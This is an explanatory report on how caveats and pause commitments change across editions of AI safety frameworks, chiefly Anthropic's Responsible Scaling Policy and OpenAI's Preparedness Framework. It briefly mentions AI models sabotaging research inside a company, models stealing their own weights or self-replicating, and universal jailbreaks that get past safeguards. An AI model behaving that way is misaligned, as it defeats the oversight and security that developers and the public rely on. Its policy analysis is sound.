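# How risk warnings and stopping conditions change across editions of AI roadmaps, safety policies and national strategies

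## What counts as a caveat, and how to follow one from edition to edition

AI companies and governments publish plans for artificial intelligence, including essays about where the technology is heading, company policies for handling dangerous models, and national strategies. Most contain caveats: warnings that something may go wrong, or conditions under which the author would stop or change course. Authors revise their plans, and each published version is an edition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has issued nine editions of its main safety policy since September 2023, according to the index in *Published company policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

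When a document is revised, a caveat can stay the same, weaken, strengthen or disappear. Telling these outcomes apart takes care, because two sentences can sound equally cautious even if only one is binding.

### Three families of document

Founders and executives write company roadmaps and mission statements, mostly for investors, recruits, customers and the press. Little beyond reputation holds a company to them. If a company drops a line about slowing down, usually no procedure requires it to explain why.

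A safety framework is a company's standing policy on catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The intended readers include regulators and outside auditors. Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management efforts as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law. In California, for example, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which found it legally unclear what would count as a violation. A vague promise is presumably harder to violate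 than a precise one, so the fine could encourage vagueness. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI instead encourages precision by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk.

Ministries write national strategies for industry, legislators and other governments. A strategy isn't normally a statute. It takes effect through laws and budgets that may not follow, and the next government can drop it.

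Safety frameworks spread quickly. METR introduced the concept in 2023, Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit in France (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, while *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen by including Shanghai AI Lab's. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no framework when METR compiled its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in late 2025.

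The Seoul pledge, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contained a strong caveat. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. They also wrote that their approaches might evolve, and promised to publish their reasons when that happened.

### Warnings, failure conditions and escape clauses

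A *warning* is a statement that something may go wrong or is uncertain, with no promise attached. For example, xAI, which makes the Grok models, wrote in its framework that advanced models without safeguards "could lower the barrier to entry for bad actors" seeking weapons, but that sentence doesn't commit xAI to doing anything about it.

A *failure condition* is a stated circumstance in which the author will stop, delay or change course. For example, Meta wrote in its first framework that "we will stop development" if a model reached the company's critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the danger.

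An *escape clause* is wording, such as "may" or "as appropriate", that lets the author depart from a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of wording around the pause commitments in most of the twelve frameworks they scored.

One tally cannot cover all three, because the same word can serve different purposes. In "models may help novices build weapons", "may" expresses doubt about the world, and the sentence is a warning. In "we may pause training", it leaves the company free not to pause. Replacing "will" with "may" in a commitment therefore makes the text sound more careful while binding the company less. xAI made this kind of change in 2025. Its February draft committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but the August edition read "we may notify".

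### If-then commitments, thresholds and safety cases

Most failure conditions in safety frameworks are if-then commitments: if a model has a certain ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it through an extended example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

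In Karnofsky's example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only in a form that would reliably keep a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or keep the model, which probably means pausing development as the model nears the tripwire.

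The appeal is partly political. People who think the ability is imminent can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive, because the second group expects the commitment to require little more than testing.

Companies usually call the tripwire a *capability threshold*. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. Nobody can test a weapons threshold directly, so developers test easier tasks, such as answering expert questions in biology, and can leave a buffer by acting when the model seems close to the threshold. A later edition can loosen the policy by redefining the capability, switching to a less demanding test, lowering the required safeguards or softening the commitment to pause. A reader who checks only whether that commitment is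 still there will miss the first three changes.

One tool for judging whether safeguards are good enough is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. It may rest on inability (the model can't do the dangerous thing), on control (it could, but the protections would prevent harm) or on alignment (it is unlikely to attempt harm). A safety case becomes outdated as attackers learn, so the duty to update it matters. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In the September edition, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". That edition weakened this commitment while adding a danger the February one did not cover, harmful manipulation.

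### Marginal risk and the competitor clause

Many thresholds depend on a comparison. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds relative to some baseline, not the total risk. The baseline might be what an unaided human can do, the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's previous model, or a rival's model.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model passes a marginal risk test. Marginal risk can be measured against a fixed baseline, the level of risk before modern AI, or against the level of risk after the previous model's release. Suppose every developer tolerates an increase of up to 2 units, and each new model adds 1.5. Measured against the previous level, each of the first ten releases passes, even though together they add 15 units of risk. Measured against the fixed baseline, the second release already fails, because the total increase has reached 3 units. *Distinguishing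 Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same argument in general terms and adds that developers are inconsistent about specifying which baseline they use.

There is a real case for the moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which gives the industry's view, says that fixed standards provide consistency but could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker protections. Karnofsky had already suggested an escape clause for roughly this situation, under which a company might stop following its commitments if a rival that ignored them came close to building more capable models. An escape clause that applies when rivals have weaker safeguards is a *competitor clause*. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen companies with frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly,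 to risk measured against competitors' models.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such a clause reliably. A company would have to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise total risk. Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models have crossed the threshold. Whether total risk would rise depends on the type of harm. If one permissive model is enough for a would-be attacker, a second may add little, though an attacker could do more damage with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. Harm to users' mental health probably grows with the number of people exposed, so lowering safeguards against it would probably not meet the clause's third condition.

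### Six fates and a ladder

To follow a commitment from one edition to the next, a reader looks for its counterpart in the new text and compares the two. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts such changes and sorts the results into six categories: the company kept the commitment, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it, moved it to another document or to a list of non-binding recommendations, or added a new one.

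A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how strongly they are bound, what the company discloses, or what consequence follows. Rewording that keeps the same force doesn't count, but small words can affect whether a change is material. Under Zhu's rules, dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because the list sets the scope, while dropping one after "for example" is not.

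Strength has its own four-level scale. The strongest level is "must", "will", "commit to" and plain statements of practice such as "we test every model". The second is "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third is "may", "could" and "consider", and the weakest is "recommend" and "encourage".

Two of Zhu's choices affect what the method can find. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it is strengthened in some ways and weakened in others. This makes the method more likely to find erosion, so Zhu flags those cases for separate checking. Zhu also leaves out general statements about risk, so the method covers commitments and their loopholes, and warnings have to be tracked by other means.

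Here is an invented passage from an invented company's framework, in four editions.

| Edition | Text | Change from the edition before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, we will halt its training until an outside auditor confirms that our safeguards work. | (first edition) |
| 2 | If a model can guide a novice through making a biological or chemical weapon, we will stop its training until an outside auditor confirms that our safeguards work. | Commitment strengthened |
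| 3 | Advanced models may bring severe and irreversible harms, and nobody can yet predict when. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological or chemical weapon, we may pause its training, as appropriate, while we review our safeguards. | Warning added; commitment weakened |
| 4 | Advanced models may bring severe and irreversible harms, and nobody can yet predict when. We will publish a report on these risks every six months. We recommend that all developers pause training when a model can guide a novice through making a biological or chemical weapon. | Warning kept; reporting commitment added; pause commitment moved to a recommendation |

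The second edition is stronger because its scope now takes in chemical weapons. The switch from "halt" to "stop" is mere rewording.

The third edition removes most of the promise. "Will" weakens by two levels to "may", and "as appropriate" gives the company a second way to avoid the commitment. The edition also drops the outside auditor, and the pause now lasts only as long as the company's own review. However, this is the first edition to include a risk warning, and the warning is rather alarming.

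The fourth edition keeps the pause only as advice to the whole industry, which puts it on the bottom rung, and it no longer binds the company. If the company had deleted the sentence, the fate would be "removed". The new reporting duty is a firm commitment and deserves credit as one, but it only requires the company to publish a report, and no result in that report would oblige the company to stop.

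### Why length and word counts mislead

Length is a poor measure of caution. The four versions run to 26, 28, 40 and 46 words, which would make each edition more cautious than the last. Counting hedges is no better, because "may" appears twice in the third edition, once as a warning and once as a loophole, and a simple count treats both as extra caution. Counting firm verbs doesn't distinguish the first edition from the last, since each contains one "will".

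Real documents have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It judged that these frameworks had "weak teeth" and that some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority.

Counting edits is hardly better. Anthropic's marked-up comparison of editions 3.0 and 3.1 of its policy shows fifteen edits. Zhu coded six as editorial and the other nine as making up five material changes.

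Checklists of what each document contains work better, but they still don't show how strong the commitments are. METR's survey found conditions for halting deployment in eight frameworks in March 2025 and in nine that December. The addition was xAI's, whose draft, by METR's reading, had no such condition. Between the two surveys, xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several other commitments, which Stelling and colleagues read as loosening them. Both readings can be right, but a tally of companies with a halting condition records only the added condition, not the weaker wording elsewhere.

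## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its safety framework eight times and has narrowed its promise to pause. In 2023 the company said it would stop scaling up its models whenever its safeguards fell behind them. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in situations that depend on what its rivals are doing. It also made smaller edits, some of which tightened the policy.

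The early editions used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models get more dangerous. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 mainly addressed the risk that people with modest resources might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It had a deployment standard, to keep users from getting help with such weapons, and a security standard, to keep thieves from taking the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them later.

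### The pause commitment

Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. It committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build bigger models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. This applied regardless of why the safeguards were late or whether anyone knew how to build them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.0, 2024) opens with the same promise, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the procedure became more gradual. If a model turned out to need ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" to an acceptable level. It could start with temporary measures that gave the same assurance, and would take harsher steps, such as withdrawing the model, only if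 those fell short. The words "promptly" and "acceptable" leave more room for judgment than "pause" does.

Further down, the text kept a pause on training. If a model still in training became about as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until that security was in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both begin with the 2024 sentence about not training or deploying, and the training pause was still there in May 2025. By then the commitment to stop covered less than it had in 2023, but Anthropic still stated it as something it "will" do.

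Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed the policy substantially on 24 February 2026. It keeps only a reduced form of the pause, in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay can end once Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or without such an argument if it stops believing that it has "a significant lead".

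In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay until it does. In the third, a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

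Anthropic has made no commitment to delay if a rival is close behind and careless. It also hasn't committed to delay when it can't tell which scenario it is in, since both of the delay scenarios require clear or strong evidence. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell.

The trigger also narrowed. For now, a model counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under the older editions, a dangerous weapons capability could lead to a pause. Under 3.0, a model that could help a team design a new pandemic pathogen but couldn't speed up AI research that much would trigger neither delay. Anthropic instead makes a firm commitment to apply protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 ones to the most likely routes to such weapons, but this commitment doesn't include a stopping condition.

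The document keeps the older, unconditional standard in a column of recommendations for the whole industry. Several entries say "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its models won't enable a particular catastrophe. Anthropic describes these recommendations as its "north star" but adds that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company therefore turned its old commitment into a recommendation and replaced it with a weaker commitment that depends on what rivals do.

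### Four smaller caveats

Version 1.0 required a full round of dangerous-capability tests at least every three months, or sooner if a model's effective compute (its training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed on its updates page that it had finished its latest round three days late. It said the extra days had allowed better elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do), and it extended the interval to six months.

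The reason is fair, because a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability, but a three-day delay would seem to justify an extension of only a few days. The same disclosure listed three other shortfalls. Testers had replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, had skipped some basic elicitation techniques, and in one domain had not designed tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy required. Anthropic said it would track the gaps in elicitation and do better, but it responded to the other two shortfalls, and to the late tests, by changing the policy's text. It judged that all four shortfalls had posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility as well as better tracking of compliance. By version 3.0, the fourfold trigger appeared only in the changelog's history, and the fixed interval applied to published reports.

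Anthropic had also committed to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that it would never be training toward a threshold it had not yet defined. Version 2.1 dropped this commitment on 31 March 2025 because, according to the changelog, dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic replaced it with a commitment to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

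The new promise requires only a review when an upgrade comes, whereas the old one required a definition in advance. But version 2.1 partly served the old promise's purpose. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs, split the AI research threshold in two and said more about the safeguards each would need. The changelog lists both the removed commitment and its replacement. The note about 2.1 on Anthropic's website mentions only the replacement, so someone who read just the note would have learned that a commitment was added but not that one was removed.

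The third change, made in version 2.2 on 14 May 2025, was to a footnote. The new wording excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic had to defend against ordinary sophisticated insiders. On 22 May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time.

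Anthropic called the revision minor and gave substantive reasons for it. It argued that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, and that the danger from automated AI research would come from models sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft. The argument's weakness is its assumption that stolen weights would reach few people. One insider who posted them online would give everybody an unguarded model. The timing of the revision is only suggestive, because it is unknown whether Anthropic could have met the older standard on 22 May. But the text does establish that the standard Anthropic activated was easier to meet than the one in force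 until 14 May.

Version 3.0 addresses insider threats again. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for worrying behavior by staff and AI systems. It also recommends that, once AI can automate research, all AI companies be able to prevent even malicious employees with full access, including the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe. Only this recommendation sets a security standard, and it isn't binding.

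The fourth caveat disappeared. The 2.x editions listed capabilities, including cyber operations, that needed more investigation and might later call for stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 has no such list and no threshold for cyberattacks. This is a silent change, because neither the changelog entry, which just calls the edition "a comprehensive rewrite", nor the announcement it points to mentions the omission. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but outside the policy that might have tied stronger safeguards to the results. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the documentation for Anthropic's November 2026 models, shows a chapter on cyber separate from the chapter on evaluations under the scaling policy.

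### What version 3.0 added

The most substantial addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly released model and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether it thinks it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risk.

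Anthropic partly addresses the worry about shifting baselines by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose. If the company relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. The 2.x editions had no provisions this developed for the same situation.

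The other main addition is outside review. An independent reviewer must examine the report whenever it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly unredacted version and may publish criticism that reveals no confidential information. Anthropic called outside review an experiment and said in February that none of its models required it yet.

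Anthropic ran reviews even though the policy did not require them. One was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written at METR and published in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, which gave it much more control than the policy allows over a compulsory review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

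Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Most of the additions are firm, and they oblige Anthropic to measure, explain and publish. If a Risk Report concluded that the danger was high, the policy would require more explanation and more signatures, but it would not require a stop outside the scenarios in the appendix.

### The dispute over the rewrite

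In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said part of its original plan had worked. The policy had pushed its staff to build better filters against weapons requests, and rivals had adopted similar frameworks. The company said other parts of the plan had failed for three reasons.

The first reason was that the evidence about risk was ambiguous. Anthropic had expected a model to cross a threshold visibly, which would give the company evidence to show governments and competitors. But its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. The second reason was that governments had shifted their focus toward competitiveness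 and growth. The third was that the safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had described its own top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

All three rest on an argument about collective action, which Anthropic makes in the policy's introduction. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In the post, Anthropic also said it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy. It instead changed the commitment openly, before the higher levels forced a decision. That deserves some credit, because outsiders would have found looser definitions harder to spot.

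The argument from ambiguity is the weakest of the three. Anthropic says it responded to the unclear biology results by activating ASL-3 as a precaution. The old rule therefore handled ambiguity quite well as a rule for Anthropic, though ambiguity weakened its value as evidence for persuading others.

The 2023 policy called for a pause when the necessary safeguards could not yet be built, so dropping the pause because those safeguards may be unachievable removes it in the very case it was meant for. But Anthropic's reply has some merit, because if pausing alone would leave the world no safer, keeping the promise would satisfy the policy's text and fail its purpose. The disagreement is about whether a pause by one leading company would slow the others or buy time for governments, or would only let a rival take its place. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic warns of the latter but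 offers no evidence about how rivals would react, and it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

A defender could add that Anthropic never made an unconditional promise that it could break, because it always reserved the right to revise the policy and always made allowance for rivals. The earlier texts partly support this. Version 1.0 allowed updates with the board's approval, the 2.x editions called the approach "iterative", and each edition had some kind of competitor clause.

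| Editions | The commitment | What rivals could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Pause scaling or delay deployment when safeguards fall behind | In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could loosen the restrictions, after consulting governments |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards; pause training if security isn't ready | If a rival passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own |
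| 3.0 onward (2026) | Delay if clearly in the lead, or to match rivals that are all demonstrably careful | If a rival is close and careless, there is no commitment to delay |

The claim about rivals is correct but limited, and Anthropic's account in version 3.0 is slightly inaccurate. The company wrote that its previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but a footnote in the 2.x versions allowed an exception if a competitor was acting recklessly. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 essay on if-then commitments had suggested a similar exception.

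The exception that allowed Anthropic to continue rather than hold back became broader with each edition. In 2023 it required something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe. In 2024 an ordinary rival with weak safeguards was enough, though Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Both editions made holding back the default and required a reason to continue, but since version 3.0 Anthropic continues by default and needs evidence to justify a delay. When the facts are unclear, as Anthropic expects them to be, this reversal matters more than the wording of any one scenario.

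Anthropic had the right to revise the policy and followed its procedure for doing so, but that doesn't show that the promise stayed the same. In the changelog entry for 2.0, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment" on training and deployment, and the next two editions repeated that commitment at the top of the first page. By May 2025, Anthropic had told anyone relying on the commitment three times that it still held.

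### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic then revised the new text four times in under five months.

Version 3.1, in April 2026, added a sentence on pausing. As worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which is still in force, the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where none of the appendix's scenarios applies. Anthropic explained, accurately, that readers had found the earlier language unclear and that it had always been free to do this. Even with "strongly", "consider" is on the third of the four rungs of strength, so the sentence expresses an attitude but leaves the decision open. Version 3.1 also changed how Anthropic uses internal feedback. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to critique each Risk Report, whereas now the company will "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", with no mention of the reviewers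 being separate.

Version 3.2 strengthened outside review. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand a review and to approve the choice of reviewer, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it. The Trust also gained a right to regular briefings.

In May, version 3.3 raised the capability required to cross the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons but lowered the required level of harm. Under 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced, expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under 3.3, it must be able to substitute for one of the world's few hundred or so leading specialists, but the potential harm need only be comparable to COVID-19. A footnote suggests measuring the model's contribution against a fixed baseline, a world in which the best available AI is from 2023.

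The most consequential edits were to the threshold for automated AI research, because it determines which models count as highly capable and therefore when the remaining delay commitments apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gave two ways to cross it. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost of the humans, or the pace of AI progress had doubled, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years of progress into one, which doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve. If training compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times, so at double the pace it would grow by 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

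Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect if AI weren't contributing much to the research. In July, version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained pace ever seen without such help, and progress has to be double both.

Suppose the fastest past progress was ninefold a year. The easy gains then run out, and progress would slow to threefold a year if AI researchers weren't keeping it at ninefold. Two years of threefold progress make ninefold, so AI has doubled the pace, which meets version 3.1's test for speed. It doesn't meet version 3.4's, which requires double the best past pace, or 81-fold a year. Anthropic described this case in its changelog and defended the result, arguing that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and that there is less reason to expect progress to take off if AI is only offsetting a slowdown. Version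 3.4 also changed a condition about further acceleration from "could" to "seems likely", which is harder to meet. The reasoning is coherent and Anthropic disclosed the main change, but the edition made the only remaining trigger for a delay harder to reach while the company was getting closer to it.

The rest of 3.4 changed the rules for reports. Anthropic must now disclose when it has redacted something, as it had already done voluntarily. Version 3.0 had promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Under 3.4, at least 200 employees get it and the others get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for this change. Reports may also describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and different reviewers may review different sections.

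### When the threshold arrived

If Anthropic had been redrawing the research threshold to avoid meeting it, it stopped soon afterward. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. Unlike the October review, this one drew on extensive non-public data.

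Five days later Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, dated the day before. In that documentation, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the determination in the filing rested on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. The 3.4 wording allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Mowshowitz was less forgiving, and headed part of the review of the documentation "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's label for the risk from automated research.

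With the threshold met, what the appendix requires depends on whether Anthropic has a clear lead. Its filings to go public suggest that it wouldn't claim one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reads them as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and as showing that the company won't slow down on its own. A company that expects to lose if it hesitates can hardly have clear evidence that nobody else is close. If Anthropic lacks that evidence, the first delay commitment lapses as soon as its threshold is reached, and the second applies only if every close rival can make a strong safety case.

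Anthropic nevertheless halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause doesn't extend to development. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He described the company's recent steps as voluntary and said he hoped to formalize them over time.

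They were still not in the policy in early December. When Anthropic updated its index of editions on 2 December 2026, the latest version listed was still 3.4, from July. The company was holding back models under a decision it could reverse at will, a freedom that version 3.1 had spelled out. The 2023 policy would have required it to hold them back until the safeguards were ready.

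## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has published two editions of its safety framework, compared with Anthropic's nine. Both OpenAI editions restrict further development of a model that reaches the highest danger level, "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI found that a model called Astra might have reached that level. The company paused part of the work, announced that it would rewrite the framework, and released the model on 3 September under the existing edition.

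OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out on 18 December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. It would release only models rated Medium or below with safeguards, and continue developing only those rated High or below. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) repeated the development rule in an update for the AI summit in Paris.

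Two months later, on 15 April, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that rule. It keeps only the High and Critical levels, and an appendix lists twelve "key changes".

| Subject | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Yes |
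| Critical | No further development, except to improve safety, until safeguards bring the risk down to High | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard; safeguards also required during development | Only in general terms |
| Unknown risks | List "almost certainly not exhaustive"; a standing process to find new risks | Periodic review of the list | New process yes, lost warning no |
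| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Outside access | Independent audits; continued access for researchers and governments | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | No |
| Distilled and fine-tuned models | No exemption | Ordinarily no extra safety measures if the parent model is below High | No |
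| Rivals | No clause | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions | Yes, but not that safeguards could fall |

### What High and Critical require

Under the Beta, OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by repeating the dangerous-capability tests on the protected model. In the changelog, it rightly called this approach "flawed", since a model trained to refuse will do badly on such a test even if a determined user could get around the refusals. Under version 2, OpenAI assesses how well each safeguard works.

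The updated framework uses a better method but sets a vaguer standard for release. The framework used to require a particular rating on a published scale. Now the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership decides whether to release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing version 2, describes this as a stronger requirement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible but objected that OpenAI hadn't said how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

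OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no operational role. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that the levels could be called non-functional, but thought they had helped people compare how dangerous different models were.

Version 2's Critical rule requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This wording is blunter than anything in the Beta's version and makes the rule look firmer, but specifying a safeguard is easier than building one. Other passages mostly make up for this by requiring safeguards that actually minimize the risk during development, though they don't say what a Critical standard would be. The appendices describe safeguards and security controls for High models only, and OpenAI wrote that it expected "to further update this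 Preparedness Framework" before any model reached Critical.

OpenAI also changed what counts as Critical, making it easier to reach in some respects and harder in others. Under the Beta, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires this only "in many hardened real-world critical systems", which is much easier to satisfy, so the duty to halt applies sooner. This strengthened the commitment, but OpenAI didn't mention it in the changelog. The change also partly answered Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, that the Beta's Critical thresholds seemed too high.

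The threshold for AI research, by contrast, rose. In the Beta, a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to double the efficiency of computation. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Anthropic's later threshold for the pace of progress is a doubling. The Beta also rated a model Critical if it could steal its own weights or survive and copy itself in the wild. Version 2 moves self-replication to a list of research topics, which carry no duty to halt.

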